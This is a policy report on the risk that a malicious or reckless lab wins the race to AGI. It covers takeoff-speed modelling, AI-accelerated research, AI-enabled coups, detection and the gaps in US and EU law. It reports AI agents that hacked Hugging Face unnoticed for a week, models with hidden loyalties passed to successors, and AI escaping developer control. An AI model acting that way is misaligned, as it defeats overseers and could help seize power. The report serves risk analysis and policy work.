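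METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had a rare look at unreleased frontier models between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR used scores for both released and internal models and found that Anthropic's models had improved by about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15 before, on Anthropic's own version of the index. METR's estimate of the speed-up was higher than Anthropic's published estimate, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how far ahead those models are.

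Only three companies have held the record in the index. A newcomer that released nothing wouldn't appear there either, so another lab could have led at some point.

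## How long does a lead last, and what would it be worth to a malicious lab?

Followers have usually trailed the leaders by four to eight months. With today's AI, a lead of that length brings customers and prestige, but it doesn't let anyone overpower a government. The same lead could be worth much more once AI systems do most of the research, because the leader's best system would help build the next one while followers were still working with weaker systems.

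### How a lead compounds

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period in which this would happen. It starts when a lab has an automated coder, a system that can do the work of machine-learning engineers. It ends when the lab has a system that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls this period the takeoff and measures a lab's capability during it as F, which rises from 0 to 1:

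rate of progress = φ(F) × (research compute)^½

Here φ(F) is how productive research is when aided by a system of capability F. Gan assumes this productivity grows tenfold between the start and the end. The power of one half means a lab with four times the compute progresses only twice as fast. Gan also assumes each lab's compute doubles every six months.

Because both parts of the formula grow, progress accelerates. In the main scenario the leader takes 18 months to finish and passes the halfway point only around month 15, so the second half takes about three months. With Gan's numbers filled in, the leader's capability after t months is

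F = −log₁₀(1 − 0.492 × (2^(t/12) − 1))

Gan doesn't say where a follower would be, but we can calculate it from this formula. Suppose a follower is on the same path, four months behind in both capability and compute. When the leader finishes in month 18, at a capability of 1, the follower is at 0.41, where the leader was in month 14. The gap in capability has grown about tenfold, from 0.06 at the start of the takeoff to 0.59, though the follower is still only four months behind.

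A lab with less compute does worse. By Gan's arrival formula, a lab that starts at the same time as the leader but has r times its research compute finishes after

T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 / √r) months

For a lab with a tenth of the research compute, r is 0.1 and T is about 33 months instead of 18. The table adds two labs that reach the automated coder four months late but have as much compute as the leader. The leader's figures are from Gan, and the others follow from the same equations.

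| Lab | Finishes in month | Capability in month 18 |
|---|---|---|
| The leader | 18 | 1 |
| Four months behind in capability and compute | 22 | 0.41 |
| Starts with the leader, has a tenth of its research compute | 33 | 0.15 |
| Starts four months late, has the same research compute | 19.5 | 0.64 |
| Starts four months late, has the same total compute and no customers | 16.5 | Already finished |

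A malicious lab that could pay the $18 billion a year needed to match OpenAI's research compute would finish six weeks after the leader. It would make up some of the time lost by starting later, because it would have more chips for its early research than the leader had at that stage.

If the malicious lab had as much total compute as the leader and no customers, it would even overtake the leader, because it could put into research the 45% of compute that the leader in this scenario uses to serve customers. But it would have to pay for about twice as much compute as in the $18 billion budget, with no revenue. The leader could also respond by cutting off its own customers, and would then finish in under 15 months.

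All this depends on assumed inputs, as Gan makes clear. The 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its published forecasts for the same stretch have medians of 9 to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles run from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The follower on the same path would be at 0.25 when the leader finished if the takeoff lasted 9 months, and at 0.51 if it lasted 36 months. The main scenario also assumes that labs keep their findings private, whereas real followers can hire the leader's staff and study its products.

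### Does AI already speed up AI research?

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated the speed-up at 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that number very uncertain.

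Anthropic's researchers still use the models mostly as assistants. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full reply.

The staff reported a much bigger effect. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. One reason, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, is that human code review has become the new bottleneck. If AI made 55% of a company's work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the company would only double its speed.

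Anthropic also measures how much of its AI R&D work Claude "leads" under human supervision. Its September post on the pace of AI development put the share below 1% in February, and *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) gives 26% for August 2026. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Scores also rose on CORE-Bench, an outside test in which a model has to rerun the code behind a published paper and get the same results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and had more or less mastered the test 15 months later. But repeating someone's research is easier than deciding what to research.

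Ramez Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), where he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. He was writing in September, before METR published, but METR similarly worries that the index it used may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks with easily checked results. AI could well be speeding up the parts of research that have clear right answers while doing little for the rest.

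Even a large speed-up may not feed on itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep getting faster without any more researchers or chips. They show that this requires

a + b × c > 1

where a is how much existing methods help researchers find new ones, b is how much more capable AI helps them do so, and c is how much better methods add to AI's capability. Each is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In industries from farming to semiconductors, a is well below 1, because discoveries get harder to make. AI can make up the difference only if b and c are large enough.

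Cunningham and colleagues calculate from the available data that AI progress would sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the gain per point has been around 9%. Over ten points, that compounds to research about 2.4 times as productive, while a self-sustaining loop would need about four times. The estimate is rough and the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

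They also show that a lab could automate all its research without setting off an explosion, because its AI researchers might have to wait for data or for chips to run experiments on. A chip shortage would make a lead compound more slowly, but would also favour the labs that already had the most chips.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a theoretical paper from September 2026, describes the self-improvement loop with a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Above 1, the effects of each improvement compound from one generation of models to the next, and below 1 they fade. A lab could cross that threshold before anyone saw its progress accelerate, and progress can also be fast below it. So METR's doubling doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed it.

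If one lab's rate of progress doubled and stayed there, its lead would lengthen even without a self-sustaining loop. METR estimates that Anthropic gains 29 points a year, or nearly 10 in four months. A follower still gaining 15 points a year would need almost eight months to gain as much. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

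Secrecy could help the leader keep such an advantage. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions partly by arguing that explaining the speed-up might show others how to go faster. But METR studied only Anthropic, whose rivals may have sped up just as much.

### What winning would give

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder overpower everyone else. Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes one of the fullest cases that AI could provide one. His starting point is the Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of those of Iraq, whose army was the world's fourth largest. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people in the conflict, while Iraq lost at least 20,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human, to compress decades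 of military research into a few years. He argues that a lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the coalition's, and that a lead of months might be enough.

The military value of an AI lead depends on how much research speeds up. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of the experts gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. At ten times today's speed, a four-month lead would equal a little over three years of military progress, far less than the gap in the Gulf War. To turn four months into 20 years, research would have to be 60 times faster.

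New designs also have to become working weapons, as the political scientist James Fearon stresses in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Somebody has to build factories, work out production processes and train people to use the weapons, and rivals can catch up in the meantime. Aschenbrenner answers that hacking tools or fairly small swarms of drones might be enough. Hacking tools are more plausible for a lab, because they need no factory.

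A would-be conqueror would also face nuclear weapons, which protect North Korea from invasion even though its economy is very small next to America's. To escape retaliation, the attacker would have to destroy an opponent's whole arsenal in one attack or stop every warhead from arriving. Aschenbrenner thinks that better sensors could find submarines and that tiny drones could sabotage missiles. Fearon replies that thousands of steps would have to work the first time, with no realistic test beforehand, while the defender could use decoys, hide weapons and cut its control systems off from outside networks.

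Fearon's case seems the stronger one when the lead is short. He only has to show that the owner of a superintelligent system couldn't be sure enough of disarming a nuclear state to try it, not that such a system could never do it. His argument is weaker against a lab that wants destruction for its own sake, since retaliation might not deter it.

Other states might also act before the lab finished. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments will sabotage any project that seems close to giving a rival dominance, by methods ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They think the threat already deters the major powers. But the threat works only if governments recognise the project in time. A foreign government would also hesitate to bomb a private data centre in Texas, because that would be an attack on the United States, but it could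 still try to disrupt the lab's computers. If it stole the lab's methods instead, the lead might disappear without any sabotage.

The defenders would also have AI. In Gan's scenario, a rival that started four months late with equal research compute has a capability of 0.64 when the leader finishes. The rival may also have allies. OpenAI had access to about 11% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a malicious lab with that share could face opponents with eight times as much compute. No one knows whether many weaker systems could hold off a smaller number of much smarter ones.

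Most of these objections are about conquering other countries. A lab that wanted to take over only its home country would have an easier task, because a government can't use nuclear weapons against a company in one of its own cities. Fearon himself cites a 2025 paper on this danger, *AI-Enabled Coups* by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, which warns that the head of an AI project could build a workforce of AI systems loyal to one person, and perhaps gain control of robots and drones. The Decoder describes one of Anthropic's scenarios, in which a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

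A coup is therefore the most realistic use of a short lead. The mining heir would need to paralyse one government long enough to replace it, and to find enough people or machines to hold power afterwards. He could do this without being decades ahead of every army in the world. If the country had nuclear weapons, he would acquire them, and other states could no longer safely remove him by force.

### Whether second place is enough

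A lab that wants to seize power has a serious problem if it reaches AGI second. The government it hopes to overthrow could ask the leading lab for help, and the leading lab would have the stronger system. A coup might still work if the government or the leading lab failed to react in time, but the malicious lab couldn't count on that.

A lab that wants to kill a great many people only needs a system that is good enough, not the best one, and it would reach that level a few months after the leader did. Fearon considers this kind of danger more worrying than any first-mover advantage. He expects AGI to give more people access to biological and chemical weapons, and notes that if everyone on Earth could design a deadly pathogen, more than one person would try.

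Fearon mainly considers individuals and small groups who use somebody else's AI. A malicious lab would be more dangerous than most of them. It would own its model's weights, so no provider could refuse its requests or close its account, and it would have money and skilled staff.

The leader's head start would help defenders only if they used it, as Anthropic's partners did by looking for software vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. Defenders could do something similar with vaccines or disease monitoring. But a defence has to reach the people it protects, and the delays Fearon describes for new weapons apply to vaccines too.

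This changes the calculation for destructive labs. In the illustration that multiplied four chances, the 10% chance of finishing first cut the product from 5% to 0.5%. A lab bent on mass killing may not need to finish first. But such a lab would probably be much rarer than one that wants power, so its chance of existing should be well below the 50% the illustration assumed.

### Could a malicious lab control its own system?

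The heir's plan works only if the system does what he wants, and nobody can yet guarantee that. The Indian Express mentions several hacking incidents in 2026 involving autonomous AI agents. The best known began on 11 July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI didn't realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If a leading lab can lose track of its agents for a week, a malicious lab could too.

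In some ways, a malicious owner would have a harder time controlling his AI system than other developers do. He would need a system that helps with terrible things but never acts against him. He also couldn't show his real plans to outside testers.

He might find it easier in other ways, because obedience to one person is a narrower goal than good behaviour towards everyone, and he could read the safety research other labs published. It isn't clear which of these matters more.

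Gan takes a 75% chance that a full-speed takeoff ends in catastrophe from the AI Futures Project, and interprets this as the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Gan also tests a figure of 25% and notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10%. In the main scenario, three-quarters of the risk falls in the second half of the capability scale. The leader crosses that half in about three months, so the owner would have very little time to notice and correct a problem.

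A lead could give him more time. Gan assumes that pausing for 12 months at the start of the takeoff to do safety research would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. By the same formula, a four-month pause would cut it only to about 63%. A malicious lab with a typical lead could therefore spend its whole lead on control and still be more likely to fail than succeed.

If the lab lost control of its system, its aims might no longer matter. Rendall and colleagues point out that a superintelligent system that escaped human control could itself end up dominating the world. Any survivors would have little reason to care whether its builder had wanted to seize power or had been optimistic and careless.

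### What this means for malicious and reckless labs

The difference between a malicious winner and a reckless one therefore depends on how likely each is to keep control. Call the chance of losing control p, and assume that losing control is always a disaster. If a reckless lab wins, the chance of disaster is p. If a malicious lab wins, there is a further chance that it keeps control and then succeeds in doing grave harm. Call its chance of success in that case q, and the total becomes

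p + (1 − p) × q

The table assumes that q is one half, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Chance of losing control | Disaster if a reckless lab wins | Disaster if a malicious lab wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 87.5% | 12.5 points |
| 25% | 25% | 62.5% | 37.5 points |
| 5% | 5% | 52.5% | 47.5 points |

When methods for controlling AI are very unreliable, it makes little difference whether a reckless lab or a malicious one reaches AGI first. Reckless labs would then account for most of the danger if, as seems likely, there are more of them. As those methods improve, a reckless winner becomes much safer, while a malicious one becomes more able to carry out its plans. Research that makes AI more obedient helps both kinds of lab, so the better it works, the more important it is to know what a lab's owners want.

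The two labs might not face the same chance of losing control, either, because the heir needs a system that obeys him. Suppose he spent a year's lead on safety research and cut his risk of losing control to 40%. With q still at one half, the chance of disaster would be 70% if he won, slightly less than the 75% if a reckless lab won without pausing.

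## Would malicious aims be noticed, and could the law stop the lab?

Outsiders would notice a project of this size long before they knew what it was for. On Epoch AI's assumptions, a lab that matched OpenAI's research effort in 2026 would draw about 1.5 gigawatts of power on average across its sites, nearly twice as much as San Diego.

### Who would see what

A power company has to plan for the data centres' power demand years ahead, and local officials have to approve the buildings. Epoch AI already estimates the size of other companies' data centres from permits and satellite images. Chip sellers know how many chips they have delivered. If the lab rents, its landlord knows how many chips it uses and who pays for them.

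The purpose is much harder to see, because so little of the work would reveal it.

| Observer | What they would see | What they could learn about the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Power companies, planning officials | The site and its electricity demand | Almost nothing |
| Chip sellers, cloud companies | The number of chips and the paying customer | Very little |
| Investors | Accounts, plans, sometimes board papers | Mostly what the founder tells them |
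| Most staff | Their own part of the work | Something, if they receive odd instructions |
| The inner circle | Whom the system obeys and what it is for | The plan itself |
| Regulators | Whatever the law makes the lab report | Little, since the reports are about dangers and not motives |
| Intelligence services | Purchases, contacts and sometimes messages | Possibly the plan, if they have a reason to look |

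A lab that never planned to sell anything might still avoid hard questions from investors. Investors have already put $8 billion into Safe Superintelligence on roughly those terms, and an owner who pays for everything himself has no investors to satisfy.

Staff are better placed than anyone outside to notice a lab's malicious aims. In July 2026 Transformer published an account by Alex Turner, who had tried to stop Google DeepMind's deal with the Pentagon and then quit. Turner could object because he knew about the deal, but most employees of a malicious lab wouldn't know about its malicious aims.

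Intelligence services can intercept messages and recruit informants, so they are the outsiders most likely to discover a secret plan. But they mostly look for foreign threats, and in a democracy they need legal grounds to spy on their own citizens. They would have little reason to investigate a domestic mining heir with no foreign ties.

Even when officials are suspicious, they may take a long time to act. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it had helped get restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months. Nvidia's lawyers then contacted them, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist only on 23 November 2026. A spokesman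 said the department had followed proper procedure.

Those investigators suspected the company of breaking a specific rule, but a lab that bought its chips legally wouldn't have broken one.

### Signs with innocent explanations

Some behaviour could hint at the owner's aims. He might let only a few people decide whom the system obeys, have them train a version that never refuses an order, or keep his best model from customers who would pay billions for it. But ordinary labs also hide their methods from rivals and hold models back, and safety researchers build versions without refusals to find out how dangerous a model could be.

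False alarms are a serious problem. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 secretive, well-funded labs are malicious, and a warning sign appears in 80% of the malicious ones and 10% of the others. Eight malicious labs and 99 innocent ones would show it, so a lab with the sign would have only about a 7% chance of being malicious. That might justify an investigation, but no court would close a company because of it.

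An accident could expose the lab more clearly. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face reported the attack first and OpenAI gave its account five days later, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute. A similar escape would draw investigators even to a lab that had published nothing. They would learn a lot about its system, though perhaps not what the owner meant to do with it.

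### The example of Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, is a well-documented case of a rich private organisation that recruited scientists to help it kill large numbers of people. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Richard Danzig, Marc Sageman and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons*, a 2011 report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

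The Aum Shinrikyo sect had about 10,000 followers in Japan and many more in Russia. By some estimates it was worth around $1 billion, though nobody has established the real figure. Its money came from donations and lawful businesses, including restaurants and computer shops. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, attracted young graduates in chemistry, physics and medicine. Most ordinary followers knew nothing about the weapons.

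Aum members murdered a lawyer, his wife and their baby son in 1989, and killed eight people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994. Yet police did not raid the sect's main sites until two days after the subway attack. Officials were wary of interfering because Aum had legal status as a religious organisation.

Despite its money, Aum never produced a working biological weapon, and its chemical attacks killed far fewer people than its leaders had hoped. Danzig and colleagues attribute this partly to Asahara's absolute authority, which made the programmes easy to start and fund but distorted the work and the members' judgement of how it was going. They also found that police pressure, though weak, badly disrupted the work whenever members expected a raid.

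A lab that served one man's ambitions could have the same weakness, since staff who fear the owner may not tell him that an expensive training run has failed. But a rich lab would probably be much more competent than Aum was. Its models could be tested, and a poor score is hard to explain away. It could also hire people who had already built frontier models, whereas Aum's scientists were trying most things for the first time.

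Police would also have less evidence to act on than they had against Aum. Nerve agent is incriminating in itself, and Aum had committed murders that the police could have pursued years earlier. A lawful lab would have no earlier crimes to investigate, and its frontier model would have many honest uses. But a secret shared with many of its researchers would be more likely to get out, because AI researchers change jobs often and know people at rival labs, while Aum's scientists were believers who lived largely apart from society.

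### What the law allows before any harm is done

American frontier-AI laws in force at the end of 2026 don't let officials halt a training run on the grounds that they distrust the owner. The laws deal with dangerous effects, mostly by making developers report on them.

California's law, SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. About 43,000 H100 chips could reach that threshold in 90 days at 30% of their peak speed, so a lab trying to match the leaders' compute would easily exceed it. But Cunningham's estimate for Kimi K3 is only a quarter of the threshold, and Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is also below it.

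The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
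- escaped the control of its developer or user.

This definition doesn't depend on the owner's intent, so regulators don't have to prove what anyone was thinking. But it fits a coup badly. A system that obeyed the heir's every instruction under his close supervision would have meaningful human oversight and would not have escaped anyone's control. A takeover that killed fewer than 50 people and destroyed little property probably wouldn't count either.

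SB 53 covers models that a developer never releases. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Revenue from other companies under the same control counts toward that threshold, so an heir who still ran a large mining company would probably have to comply. A lab with billions of dollars but no sales has far fewer obligations. It must report serious safety incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the law's fines, at most $1 million per violation, apply only to developers above the revenue threshold.

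Reports every three months may also be too slow. In Gan's main scenario, the leading lab covers the second half of the takeoff in about three months, so the state might receive only one summary in that time.

Employees could warn the authorities sooner. SB 53 bars every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Other employees, such as an engineer who overheard something, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which also protects reports of SB 53 violations.

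New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. It uses nearly the same definitions as California's law but adds a requirement to disclose ownership. Under the amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue must file a statement before it develops a frontier model in the state. If the developer is privately held, the statement must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or held one in the previous five years. Developers must also report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

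Officials could use a list of owners to learn whom to investigate and when control had changed hands. The list wouldn't show what the owners wanted, and a lab with too little revenue wouldn't have to file one.

Illinois has its own law, SB 315. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as a closely related frontier safety statute, which suggests that it too addresses risks and reporting more than motives.

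#### The European Union

The European Commission has stronger powers over models on the market. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including extra duties for models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. By Cunningham's estimate, K3 would exceed that. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order its developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model.

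Intent isn't part of the European test either. More importantly, the Act applies mainly when a developer sells or supplies a model in the EU, and largely exempts research and development before that. A malicious lab that kept its system to itself would mostly fall outside it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with no sales, the maximum is €15 million, less than 0.1% of the $18 billion yearly budget.

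#### The proposed power to suspend development

The broadest new power is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed if the Secretary made a new finding. The order would also bind the lab's successors and, unless it provided otherwise, cover new models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs.

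This would cover a model that nobody outside the lab had used. A lab that defied an order would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, or about $3.7 billion a year for a single continuing violation. A lab spending $18 billion could pay that for a while, but wilful violations would also be crimes.

Intent still wouldn't be enough, because the Secretary would need to find a present or impending catastrophic risk. The definition of that risk is close to California's but also covers help in making cyber weapons. Evidence of a plan to kill people could make the risk easier to establish. But an owner with terrible aims might not pose such a risk until his system could carry them out, and by then there might be only weeks left to stop him.

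The Secretary would also have to find out. *Congress moves at tech pace* praises the bill for covering rich labs with no revenue, but the bill covers them only partly. A developer has to register, undergo audits and report on internal risks only if it has more than $50 million in revenue over three years, as well as $1 billion in AI spending. A lab that spent billions and sold nothing would have to give the government incident reports and little else until it released a model.

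The commentary identifies other gaps. The bill gives officials no power to subpoena documents and doesn't protect whistleblowers. Only the auditors of the largest developers, roughly five companies, must alert the Secretary to an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

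None of this is law yet. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan was reworking the bill in November and might go ahead without Obernolte. According to Politico, her new version includes disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Such rules would address the period when a hidden lead could grow fastest.

Other proposals would do less to address a secret model. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but only of systems offered to third parties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which would have the National Security Agency examine powerful models before release. A lab that never planned to release its model would therefore avoid the examination.

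#### Where intent does matter

Governments consider intent when they review foreign investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States assesses whether a foreign buyer has the intent and ability to harm national security, and the President can block or undo a purchase. Both can act whether or not the target has released a model. But the committee can't review an American buying an American lab, and it generally can't review a foreigner building a new company from scratch.

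Britain's National Security and Investment Act goes further, because it applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones. Someone acquiring more than a quarter of a company in a sensitive part of the AI industry must notify the government first, and ministers can consider what kind of owner the buyer would be. This law also applies only when there is a purchase, so it wouldn't cover a founder whose aims changed.

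Criminal law deals with intent most directly. In the United States, two or more people who agree to overthrow the government by force commit seditious conspiracy, even if they haven't attacked anyone. The heir's conversations with his confidants could therefore be crimes even if his research was lawful. Police who obtained a recording of those conversations could arrest him without proving anything about the model.

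This safeguard depends on the heir needing accomplices, because a person who plans alone has made no agreement with anyone. If AI systems could do the work of the inner circle, he might never have to make the criminal agreement that would otherwise expose him.

| Law | Status at the end of 2026 | Does intent matter? | Does it cover an unreleased model? | Can it stop development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
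| California SB 53 | In force | No | Yes, but the main duties depend on revenue | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | No | Yes, but the main duties depend on revenue | Only by requiring large developers to file first |
| EU AI Act | In force | No | Mostly not | No, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model on the market |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill under revision | No | Yes | Yes, if a catastrophic risk is imminent |
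| US foreign investment review | In force | Yes | Yes, if a foreign buyer invests | It can block or undo the investment |
| US conspiracy law | In force | Yes | The model is irrelevant | Police can arrest the planners |

The illustration that multiplied four chances gave a malicious lab a 50% chance of not being stopped. That looks too low for a lab that obeys the law and tells very few people about its plan. The plan would probably be discovered only if an insider talked or there was a visible accident. Officials would then have to act within weeks, using powers that mostly don't exist yet.

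### When the malicious lab is already in front

A leading lab could become malicious if the people who control it changed their aims, sold it, or lost control to a few insiders. It would already have what a newcomer must spend years gathering.

The history of past entrants suggested that a typical newcomer has about a 2% chance of being in front when AGI arrives. If the three companies that have held the record share the rest equally, each has about a 33% chance. If, for illustration, each of the three also has a 1% chance of having malicious controllers by then, the chance that one of them reaches AGI first under malicious control is 3 × 1% × 33%, or about 1%. By this rough calculation, a malicious newcomer would add as much risk only if there were a 50% chance that one existed with the money and people to compete.

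#### Who controls the leading labs

Several of the largest developers are each controlled by one or two people through shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg has around 60% of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have about half at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Elon Musk controls SpaceXAI. A board can advise such owners but would find it very hard to remove them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have arrangements meant to prevent this. Under OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025, a non-profit foundation appoints the company's board. Anthropic designed a trust to choose a majority of the company's directors, and the trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic.

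A board's formal power to remove a chief executive may not hold in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within a week. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 while the board reportedly prepared to remove him. Lau and colleagues report that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump and Vice President Vance had pressed the directors. Neither case involved a plan to seize power, but both suggest that directors who discovered one could struggle to remove a leader whom staff or politicians wanted to keep.

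#### How a lab's aims could change

In *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann worry about leaders with strong narcissistic, psychopathic, manipulative or sadistic traits. Such people may be more likely than others to seek power, and the most capable of them can hide these traits. Althaus and Baumann suggest developing character tests that are hard to fake.

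Their leading examples are dictators such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao, whose personalities nobody tested. The examples show that malevolent people sometimes reach the top of large organisations, but not how often this happens in companies. A founder could also change without being malevolent. Someone who honestly feared a rival's victory might decide that only he could be trusted with AGI, much as Musk's co-founders suspected of him in 2017.

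*AI-Enabled Coups*, the 2025 paper by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, warns of an AI workforce loyal to one person. It also warns that a leader could keep the strongest system for himself and a few allies, who could then plan with abilities that nobody else had.

The paper also describes secret loyalties, in which a model could serve its customers normally but favour one person's interests when it mattered. If that model helped to train its successor, it might pass the loyalty on. A government or an army that adopted the successor would be relying on a system that served someone else. This would give the head of a leading lab influence far beyond the company, and a newcomer with no customers couldn't match that influence.

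Such loyalties might be hard to detect. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, argues that a single merged project could install them more easily than one of several competitors could, because fewer independent people would have the expertise to expose them. Forethought calls the paper a rough note and isn't confident in its conclusions.

#### Where this route stops being lawful

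Many of the steps in a change of control can be legal. A majority shareholder may replace directors, fire a safety team or decide not to sell the best model, as long as the company meets its contractual and other obligations. Someone may also buy the company. Musk and other investors offered $97.4 billion in February 2025 for the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, and its board refused. A buyer today would need far more, since press reports suggest that Anthropic's listing could value it at $1.5 trillion.

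The leader would break the law once he deceived people entitled to the truth. Selling a government a model with a hidden loyalty would be fraud, and so would lying to shareholders about the company's purpose. Directors must serve the company and its shareholders, so using company resources for a private coup would breach their duties. An insider who altered the model without the company's permission could be guilty of a computer crime. But the leader could reach AGI before doing any of these things, which would meet this report's definition of winning lawfully.

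A leading lab would also have thousands of employees who might notice malicious aims, most of whom had joined a company with publicly stated aims. Large developers face the most extensive reporting duties, and outside testers examine many of their models. But officials might also trust a company they had worked with for years, and accept another gigawatt data centre from it when they would question one from an unknown company.

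The laws would offer even less protection if the insiders were in government. The California, New York and federal definitions of catastrophic risk all exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government". A president who claimed legal authority to use a lab's systems against opponents could argue that the definitions didn't apply.

### Secrecy and reluctance in a race

Competition encourages secrecy, which makes a malicious lab harder to recognise. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that Safe Superintelligence was worth $32 billion at its last known valuation and had about 320 words on its website. Investors see this secrecy as a company protecting its ideas. The same secrecy would attract attention in a field where labs published their work and sold their best systems.

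Forethought points out, though, that competition can also reward labs for scrutinising each other's systems and for looking more responsible than their rivals. But if a lab sold nothing, its rivals would have little to examine apart from what its former employees told them.

Governments in a race have reasons not to restrict their own labs. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily show the government their most powerful models. The order explicitly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk. An earlier order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and in March the White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

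That reluctance may be weakening. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the same week OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice.

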